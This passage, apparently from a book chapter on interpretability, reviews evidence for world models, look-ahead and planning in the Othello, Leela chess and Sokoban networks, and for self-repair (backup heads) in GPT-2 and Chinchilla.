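The *compression* test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The pair scores 1 if the model does and 0 otherwise. The *distinction* test takes two sequences that lead to different states. Some continuations are possible from the first state but not the second, and the test's recall score is the share of these that the model allows after the first sequence but not the second.

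Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on directions for trips between points in Manhattan. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks through the streets. A perfect model would score 1 in every column.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe for current location | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
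|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new trips. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of trips with valid directions fell from 99% to 69%, and it fell to 8% when they replaced 10%. The network trained on random walks still gave valid directions for 74% of trips when they replaced three quarters of its turns. Large language models also did poorly on compression. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about the seating order of three people when the clues fixed the answer, but scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike. GPT-4 is several generations old by late 2026, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

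The Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Nanda and colleagues found the linear board in the network trained on random games, and Lin and colleagues found the local rules there. Individual rules sometimes give wrong results, but later layers correct them, and the network then treats different move sequences that reach the same position almost identically.

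Random games may help because they reach positions that good players avoid. But there were also far more of them, 20 million compared with about 140,000 championship games, so the benefit could come from variety, quantity or both. The taxi networks partly test whether quantity matters. The network trained on altered distances had about ten times as many routes as the one trained on true shortest routes, but its world model was hardly more consistent.

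## Chess networks that look ahead and then overrule the result

Othello-GPT had to work out the current board from a list of moves, but it only needed to find legal moves. A chess network that receives the board as its input may have to work out where the pieces could be a few moves later to choose a good move. Researchers have tested for this look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine.

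Leela combines a neural network with an outside search program. For each position, the network outputs a policy, which gives a probability to each legal move, and a value, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search program uses both to explore a tree of future positions. Most of the experiments below leave out the search program, so the network has to pick its move in a single pass and any look-ahead must happen inside it. Playing this way, a Leela policy network reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

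The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 100 million weights. It treats each of the 64 squares the way a language model treats a token, so every square has its own list of activations, and attention heads copy information between squares. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the source square, where the piece starts, and the target square, where it lands.

Chess is useful for distinguishing look-ahead from pattern recognition because people have written chess programs that look ahead, so they know what to look for in a network. A tactical puzzle also has one best line of play, so researchers know exactly which future moves a network would need to represent to look ahead. A network using pattern recognition would not need to represent those moves. For example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once is often well placed, and a network could learn to recognise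 that geometry without considering any later move.

### A knight sacrifice on g6

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its experiments with a puzzle in which White sacrifices a knight. The knight moves to g6 and gives check to the king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the file in front of the king. White then mates by moving a rook from d4 to h4, the third move counting both players' moves. A rule against losing pieces would reject the knight move, which makes sense only because it leads to mate.

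They chose such puzzles from about 900,000 on Lichess. They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves, and every puzzle in which Leela gave less than 50% to any of them. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. The results therefore describe only hard tactical positions that Leela solves.

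For activation patching, the researchers made many versions of each position with one small change, such as an extra pawn. They kept a version that made the right move bad according to Leela but hardly affected the smaller network. In the knight puzzle, the change was at h6, between h4 and the king. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced its activations with those from the altered position, one square and one layer at a time.

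In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, the largest effect came from patching g6, where the network computes the score for the knight move. In the layers between, it came from patching h4, the square where the rook would land two moves later. Neither the input nor the design of the output stage explains why h4 matters so much.

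To measure these effects over all the puzzles, Jenner and colleagues used the log odds of the right move:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the altered one and the targets of the first and third moves. This averaged 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

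### Information that travels from h4 to g6

The information at h4 has to reach g6 before it can change the score of the knight move. One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12 (L12H12), often carries it there. An attention head has 64 × 64 weights, which set how much information each square receives from every other square. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 weights in L12H12 was the one from the third move's target to the first move's target.

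Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18% or less. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million such weights, so it would be surprising for one to matter this much unless the network used the future move.

Other heads seem to compute what a piece would do after it arrives. Out of 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues found 22 whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop and 29 that follow a rook. They tested these heads only in puzzles that continue beyond the third move, where that move's consequences still matter. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of its target square, except back to the square the rook came from. They did the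 same for knights and bishops, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other types of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move. The probe receives the target of the first move, g6 in the knight puzzle, and gives every square y a score:

s(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_g6)

Here h is a square's list of activations, and U and V are learned tables of weights that compress each list to 32 numbers. An attention head compares two squares in the same way, apart from a constant. The probe should give the square h4 the highest score. It found the right target in 92% of puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The patching and weight-blocking experiments show that the network also uses information at the same square.

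In Daniel Filan's interview *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner says that the effects are large where they appear but that some of the selected puzzles show none. He guesses that the network always looks ahead to some extent, but that heuristics often determine the move anyway. If so, ablating look-ahead would have no effect in those positions.

### Patterns several moves long

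In the discussion below Jenner's 2024 forum post of the same title, one reader argued that none of this distinguishes look-ahead from pattern recognition. In the reader's account, the network first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It then learns that the knight sacrifice fails if a black bishop can drop back to h6 to block the rook, or if a black knight guards h4. The output of a network that had learned this pattern and its exceptions would also depend on whether h4 is free, so patching h4 would ruin its answer too.

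The reader thought a pattern recogniser and a network that looks ahead would generalise differently. If no training position had contained the blocking bishop, a pattern recogniser would miss it, even if it could compute that the bishop can reach h6. A network that looked ahead would represent the position with the rook on h4, find the bishop's reply and reject the sacrifice.

Jenner answered that there is a continuous range between the two. A network might learn the sacrifice for exactly these squares, or also for the mirror image with the king on a8, or for any piece that lands on g6, and so on up to a fully general procedure. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle. He took the attention heads as evidence that Leela uses the same mechanisms to consider future moves in many different positions.

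The reader later tested the network on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with exactly one winning move. Composers design these problems to be hard to guess, and the positions differ from those in ordinary games. The policy chose the right first move in just over half the problems, and longer mates were no harder for it than short ones. The network's estimated chance of winning averaged about 40% for the mates it solved and about 30% for those it missed. A player who had seen the mate would have been nearly certain of winning. The reader concluded that deliberate calculation does not account for a substantial part of the network's success.

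Jenner suspected that the composed problems were so hard that Leela often found the first move without understanding why it worked. He had tried to exclude such lucky hits from his own puzzle set by removing puzzles that the weaker network could solve. But he agreed that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength and that most of its weights probably store knowledge and patterns. He wrote that he had avoided claiming any ratio of reasoning to recall because he did not know what it would mean to classify Leela as doing one or the other. He claimed that its computation has a particular structure, in which representations of specific future moves affect the choice of the current move.

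The experiments support that claim well. L12H12 connects the target squares of future and present moves anywhere on the board. A collection of unrelated patterns, each tied to its own squares, would not explain this. But a general algorithm must also work on combinations that were not in the network's training data, and neither side tested this directly.

The experiments also don't show what the network is looking ahead for. In his post, Jenner writes that Leela probably has no separate, replaceable representation of its objective. In a reply to a commenter, he adds that the results so far probably wouldn't reveal whether Leela was "trying" to win or pursuing something that usually goes with winning. The finding therefore bears more on the mechanism claim than on the agency claim.

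### Different heads for different positions

In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the other puzzles, the evidence for look-ahead was generally weaker. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by where the pieces land to examine this difference. Each new square gets the next number, so the knight puzzle, with moves to g6, g6 and h4, has the pattern 112. The table shows which attention heads mattered most for each pattern when Cruz patched one head at a time.

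| Pattern | Where the first three moves land | Most important heads |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | Two on one square, the third elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | All on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The last two on one square | None stands out |
| 123 | Three different squares | None stands out |

L12H12 also matters more when the line leads to checkmate, whereas L12H17, another head in the same layer, is more active in longer lines that don't end in mate. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found therefore relies partly on components whose role depends on the kind of position, much as the mechanism claim describes.

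But some of these components are more general than a rule for one tactic. L12H12 responds to two moves on one square followed by a move elsewhere, both at the start of a line and two moves into it. In some five-move puzzles, it carries information from the fifth move's target back to the first's. Probes could also find the seventh move's target more often than probes on a random network, although their accuracy was low.

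Cruz then looked for signs that the network considers more than one line, because Jenner and colleagues had distinguished look-ahead, which may follow a single line, from search, which compares several. Cruz selected 609 positions in which Leela gave two moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the square where the third move in the second option's line would land often made Leela more likely to choose the first option. The network therefore uses information about the later moves of both lines. But this does not show that it compares their outcomes. Probabilities must add up to one, so if two separate heuristics each supported one of the moves, weakening one heuristic would also make the other move more likely.

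Jenner had tried something similar in a few positions where either of two moves starts a mating sequence. Interfering with one move left the network's estimated chance of winning high, but interfering with both lowered it sharply, as if only one of the two had to work. He told Filan that his team never tested this systematically. Cruz could not determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

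### Playing strength layer by layer

Even if a network looks ahead, its final choice may depend on something else. To investigate this, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the logit lens to read off the move that Leela would choose after each layer. Because Leela rescales its activations within every layer, they adapted the method to set the contributions of all later layers to zero but keep the rescaling steps.

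They played the policies from different layers against each other from 200 standard openings and calculated Elo ratings. A 400-point lead corresponds to a score of about 91%. They also followed the policies on single puzzles, including one that uses the same trick as the knight puzzle with the colours reversed. Black's knight goes to g3, a pawn takes it, and a rook mates on h6. The table shows the ratings and the percentage that each layer's policy gave to four of Black's moves in this puzzle.

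| After layer | Elo rating | Knight to g3 (correct) | Queen takes b2 | Queen to g1, check | Rook to h6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 730 | 2 | 24 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 997 | 27 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| 9 | 1055 | 19 | 0 | 49 | 9 |
| 12 | 1356 | 28 | 0 | 3 | 52 |
| 13 | 1670 | 49 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 14 (final) | 2268 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy's preferred move changes between layers. In layer 2 it favours captures, and in layer 9 it favours a queen check that would lose the queen for nothing. In layer 12 it favours the rook move that mates after the sacrifice but loses if Black plays it before the sacrifice. Each choice looks like a recognisable heuristic, and the later ones are more sophisticated.

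Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, hardly changes until layer 11 and then climbs by 1,151 points in the last three layers. The overall rise suggests that the policies are meaningful, although the middle layers could look weaker than they are because the logit lens decodes them inaccurately.

### Solutions that disappear

In many puzzles, a middle layer's policy solves the position but the final layer's does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They collected 8,648 of them using nearly the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, except that the final policy had to fail. When they applied the original criteria, they got 23,601 solved puzzles, so forgotten puzzles are more than a third as numerous. To make sure that Leela could follow the winning line, they also required it to give each of the solver's later moves more than 50% probability once the earlier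 moves had been played.

In the puzzles Leela fails, the solution involves a sacrifice 87.3% of the time, and its first move is a check 76.9% of the time. In 68.3% of these puzzles, Leela instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Nearly half of the lines end in checkmate.

Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela on the position after the right move and on the position after the move its policy chose. In 97.0% of the puzzles, Leela's estimated chance of winning was higher after the right move. This shows that the network can distinguish the better of the two positions once the move has been made, but not that the policy had the same information when it chose.

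Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. They did so because, with more than a dozen middle layers, one could find the right move by chance, and layers that favor checks and captures will solve some puzzles without look-ahead. Patching the third move's target square again had an outsized effect in the middle and late layers. Removing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. The probes correctly predicted the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones.

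In one forgotten mate in two, removing that weight cut the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead was supporting the move even though the final policy rejected it. Among forgotten puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after layer 13, removing the weight displaced the move in 29.9%. In the rest, the move stayed first, so other heads or simpler heuristics must have supported it too.

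In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the network dropped the right move only in the last block of neurons, so most of the overruling happens after look-ahead is finished.

### A late shift towards safe play

Since Leela tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. They measured it with the scoring terms of Stockfish 8, a chess engine from 2016 whose programmers wrote separate formulas for such things as the safety of a king and the threats against a player's pieces. For each layer ℓ and each term c, they calculated

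Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) Δc(m)

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move m, and Δc(m) is how much the move changes the term. Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A policy that gives the sacrifice 60% and the quiet move 40% has an average of −20, while one that gives them 10% and 90% has an average of +5.

Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent. The late layers gave more weight to protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

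To test whether this shift causes the failures, the researchers steered the network against it. For each term, they calculated the direction in the activations that would most increase the final policy's average, then added or subtracted a multiple of it at every square. The best setting reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats after layer 13. On 10,000 general puzzles that were not used to choose the setting, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose the setting either.

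Random directions helped much less. But with the same setting, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the setting does more than restore lost answers. The right first move is a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, so a network that favored such moves more strongly would solve more of them, regardless of why it had failed before.

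Sandmann and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by measuring how closely each Stockfish term tracks these types of move. Terms that track them closely tended to work better for steering, but three of the four safety-related terms worked clearly better than this relationship predicted. The term for the opponent's threats exceeded the prediction by the most.

Sandmann and colleagues also steered the network in layer 2, long before the shift. In the forgotten puzzles that the network then solved, the right move's probability hardly changed in the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer. The steering seems to have weakened the overruling more than it improved the solution. This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but the researchers do not know how the network implements that preference. They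 ran the causal tests on only one network, although several other Leela networks also lose solutions between the middle layers and the output.

### Whether the training target is to blame

Training adjusted Leela's policy to match how often the outside search program visited each move in the training games it played. It did not reward the policy for solving puzzles. If the search had also rarely visited the sacrifices, a low probability for them would have been correct by the standard of that training.

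This was a real possibility because the policy guides the search. At each position, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average estimated result after the move, P(a) is the policy's probability for it, n(a) is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to all moves, and c is a factor that grows slowly. A low P(a) delays the first visit. Take invented numbers: c is 1, a quiet move has a probability of 0.9 and an average result of 0.1, and an unvisited sacrifice has a probability of 0.05 and counts as 0 until the search tries it. The quiet move gets about the first 28 visits, and then the sacrifice gets one. If the value estimate after the sacrifice is high, its Q rises and more visits follow.

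Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on the forgotten puzzles with the original training settings. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, and it received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have pushed the network toward the solution. The policy after layer 13 was closer to this target than the final policy was in 77.5% of the puzzles, by the measure used in training. The researchers therefore attribute the failures to the network and not to its training target.

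These positions probably never came up in training, so training could not correct the mistakes. Training did shape the last layer, which makes the network far stronger overall. At the ratings in the table, the final policy should score about 97% against the policy from layer 13. A preference for safe moves presumably helps in most games, but the network also applies it in rare positions where it is wrong. The mouse that went to the corner likewise followed a rule that had worked in training in a situation where it no longer did.

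With enough search, the complete engine can solve many of the forgotten puzzles, but it needs more search when it starts from the final policy than from the policy after layer 13. On puzzles that the final policy already solves, the last layer makes the search more efficient. Leela's look-ahead can therefore be real without deciding every move, as can the planning that researchers have found in networks trained on the box-pushing game Sokoban.

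## A Sokoban agent that learned to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so some moves are irreversible. For example, a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level becomes unsolvable unless that corner is a target. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built levels in which one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, while another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns an immediate reward, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable.

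Simple rules such as "push the nearest box onto the nearest target" fail in many Sokoban levels. A network that plays the game well is the strongest evidence against the view that trained networks have only heuristics.

### An agent without a planner

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8-square area. An agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The researchers gave it neither a search program like Leela's nor a model of how the game works.

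Their best network, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has three convolutional layers with memory. Each layer has 32 channels laid out like the board, so every square has its own place in memory. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times. Each pass is called a *tick*, and the memory carries over between ticks and between moves.

The DRC solved 99% of new levels. When the researchers gave it seven boxes instead of four, its performance fell by only 3.5%. It also solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when they made it stand still for a few steps before its first move. A planner should benefit from this extra time, but so might a set of heuristics that takes several ticks to reach an answer.

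### Arrows on the board

To find out which it was, Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC and examined its memory. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

They trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could be "never". The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the board itself, which suggests that the network had computed much of the answer. Each probe used only the 32 activations at a single square in one layer.

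The probes' predictions form routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. The routes grow over the first ticks, some forward from boxes and some backward from targets. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down into a corridor on the shortest route to a target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could not have reached the side it needed to push from next. Over the following ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the network first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected the one that had an alternative.

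These examples come from levels designed to make plans easy to see, so they don't show how often the network corrects itself. The corridor levels give a more systematic test. If the network extends a plan backward from the far end, longer corridors should require more thinking time. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra thinking steps for corridors of 2 squares, two for corridors of 10, and three for corridors of 14.

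### Making the agent follow another plan

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent uses the plan they had decoded with the probes. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, and 200 more with a short and a long route for one box. The agent normally chose the short option. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the agent's memory of each square on the short option, and the direction for the appropriate arrow to its memory of the first square on the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level using the long option. The table shows the success rates in percent, with edits based on untrained probes for comparison.

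| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, untrained probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The edits marked only the first square of the long path, so the network had to fill in the rest. But they worked less well without the "never" marks, especially for the agent's path, so much of their effect may come from blocking the short path, as a wall would.

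In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) criticised these levels as too simple and ran similar tests on hard ones with another DRC. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance, much further ahead than the few moves found in the chess network. Changing the predicted direction of a box changed its actual movement in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success with any of them. Edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end often failed, and once the editing stopped, the network usually returned to a better plan. A network that keeps revising its plan should therefore show a lower success rate, although this also makes the causal evidence less clear.

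### Walking in circles to gain time

If thinking time helps the agent by improving its plan, the plan and the benefit from thinking time should emerge together in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million training steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the plan and how many more levels the agent solved with five steps of thinking time. The two measures rose together, but this is only modest evidence because many abilities improve early in training.

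Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost points for every step. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level. In hard levels, the network's plan was less accurate than usual when a circle began, and it improved faster during the circle than at comparable times outside one. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned in training to delay until it had a better plan.

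### Search from both ends

Bush and colleagues compare the procedure to parallel bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at the same time until the two searches meet. In an ordinary search program, this can greatly reduce the number of move sequences to search. With three possible moves at each of ten steps, searching from one end gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, while searching five steps from each end gives 2 × 3⁵ = 486. Sokoban suits this method because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start. The search is parallel because a convolutional layer updates every square at once, whereas standard search programs extend one position at a time.

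Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the network's weights carry this out. Many of the 96 channels directly store planned moves. In a "push right" channel, a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Other channels store the agent's own path or combine several directions. In total, 59 channels hold parts of the plan. When the researchers stopped these channels from carrying information over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

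Some filters first mark squares next to boxes and targets. Others, which the researchers call plan-extension kernels, copy a mark to the next square. Leaving out many details of the real network, one update of a "push right" channel along a row looks like this:

R′(x) = R(x) + f R(x − 1) + b R(x + 1) + s(x)

R(x) is the activation at square x, and f and b are the weights that extend a route forward and backward. s(x) is a signal from the board that is positive where a route can start and negative at obstacles. In an invented example, a row has a box on square 1 and a target on square 7, so the agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6.

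| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | → | | | | | → |
| After one update | → | → | | | → | → |
| After two updates | → | → | → | → | → | → |

Working only from the box would take five updates. Other filters turn a route by copying a mark from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to continue straight until something blocks them. If two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one usually wins. Separate long-term channels store pushes planned for later, so a plan can include pushing one box right across a square and another down across the same square some moves later.

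The network then converts the boxes' routes into moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand one square above it, so a filter copies the "push down" marks into an agent channel, shifted up one square. Other filters extend a path from the agent to the box. The last channels pick out the direction stored at the agent's current square, and the agent moves in that direction.

### A route that runs into a wall

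Taufeeque and colleagues followed one plan on a 20 × 20 board. The network extended one route forward from the box and another backward from the target. The backward route reached a junction where it could continue up or turn left. It continued up because straight extension is stronger than turning. The network stored "push down" at each of these squares, since the box would travel in the opposite direction. At a wall the route turned left, and the network stored "push right" at each square until the route met a second wall.

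The second wall produced a negative activation. The same filters that extend a route carried this negative value back along the route and erased its marks one by one. As the "push down" mark at the junction weakened, the competing "push right" mark became active there. A new route grew left from the junction and met the one coming from the box, which completed the plan.

To test this explanation, the researchers made the negative activations near the second wall positive. The network then kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall. In similar cases from 512 levels, the same change stopped the erasure 85.1% of the time in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

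### Local rules and a plan for the whole board

The filter that extends a route resembles the rules found in Othello-GPT. It responds to a few neighbouring squares and contains no information about where the target is. But when the network applies it repeatedly over the board, along with the filters for turning and erasing, they produce a plan that connects distant squares and avoids dead ends.

Many textbook algorithms also work this way. Breadth-first search finds a shortest path through a maze by repeatedly marking the neighbours of squares it has already marked. The DRC's local rules could likewise form a general algorithm, as the move patterns in Othello-GPT arguably do.

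But the DRC's rules do not work on every board. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage, which accepts only 10 × 10 boards (8 × 8 squares plus the outer wall), with simple probes that work on any size. This version solved some levels three to four times larger in area than the training levels, but it failed on plain zigzag corridors once the board reached 16 × 16, however much thinking time it had. The later study found that the network fails on large boards because activations fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 × 25, but larger factors could leave it stuck on a bad route. The procedure therefore has the form of a general algorithm, but training adjusted its weights only for small boards.

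Researchers also disagree about whether the procedure is a search. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this, because they did not find a value attached to each plan. The network might instead use heuristics to keep improving a single plan. But in 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found rival routes active at the same time, and they interpret the strength of a route's activations as something like its value.

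But this value does not include the length of the route, even though the agent loses points for every step. In one test, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. The network normally picks short routes because they connect first. Picking the first route that connects is a heuristic, even though it operates inside a planning procedure.

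Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The evidence for internal planning is strong, but the evidence for a goal is less complete. The goal of getting every box onto a target predicts the agent's behaviour well in levels like those it trained on. However, these experiments did not separate that goal from another that coincided with it in training, as the maze tests did with the cheese and the corner.

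### What the design and the puzzle contribute

The DRC's design suits Sokoban unusually well. A push affects only neighbouring squares, which a small convolutional filter can cover, and repeated ticks let the filter's effects spread across the board. In tests by Guez and colleagues, a network with similar repeated memory layers but no spatial grid solved only 74% of levels. A ResNet, which has a grid but no memory between moves, solved 96%. Networks designed to imitate particular planning methods solved between 56% and 84%, so building in a planner worked less well than giving the network a suitable structure and letting training find a procedure.

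Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and filters in four more DRCs trained from different random starting weights, so the result does not depend on one training run. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, so memory between moves may not be essential. But Sokoban favours planning because the whole board is visible, nothing happens by chance, and a hasty move can make a level unsolvable. As Bush and colleagues acknowledge, it is still an open question whether a network with a more general design would learn to plan in an environment less suited to planning.

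Parts of the DRC also remain unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they do not know how the network comes to leave one box halfway and work on another. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes makes the network switch to a different plan that is no better. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network sometimes kept its old plan. They also tested it on levels with no agent on the board. The network still planned routes for the boxes, but in some levels it later lost the whole plan, and they could not explain why.

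## Backup pathways in language models

Much of the evidence so far comes from switching off part of a network and measuring what gets worse. In language models, when researchers remove one part, later parts often make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this *self-repair*, and it complicates the test. Self-repair seems to support the idea that networks are bundles of heuristics, since a network with several ways to reach an answer can lose one and still reach it. But a network might instead hold several copies of a single method.

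### Backup heads in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across self-repair in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". They measured performance as the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, which averaged 3.56. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

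The circuit has 26 heads and works in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a third group, the three *name movers*, attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues checked for heads they had missed by ablating all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences with unrelated names. To their surprise, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads were now supplying the name. They called the eight most influential of these heads *backup name movers*.

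Gong, Lu and colleagues measured this handover on their own prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). Removing the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%, while the backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response causes part of the recovery. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, a ratio that would be 1 if the heads contributed independently.

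### Direct and total effects

Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total of activations, which the last step converts into logits. The *direct effect* of removing a component is the change in the right answer's logit if every other component kept its original output. The *total effect* is the change when later components are free to respond. The difference measures self-repair:

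self-repair = total effect − direct effect

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, so the direct effect of removing it is −0.5. Self-repair is the actual change in the logit minus this direct effect. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later components have made up for 60% of the loss. If the logit falls by 0.7 instead, self-repair is −0.2, which means later components worked less well without the head.

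McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers can contribute more after an earlier attention layer is removed, even though they lose its output. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one case, removing layer 18 this way increased layer 20's contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

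The late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's favoured answer, also responded to the ablation by lowering it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks a component, which would make backups useful while the network is still learning, but they did not test this.

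### How much recovers, and how reliably

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers, in models from several families, and used general text instead of one kind of prompt. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In every family, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete.

This compensation was also very noisy. When the same head was removed, later components might make up for most of the lost effect on one token and almost none on the next. Sometimes they overcorrected, and the right answer's score rose. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of that effect had no clear relation to the damage from removing the head. The 70% figure is an average for whole layers in one model answering one kind of question, so we can infer little from it about any single case.

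### Three ways to compensate

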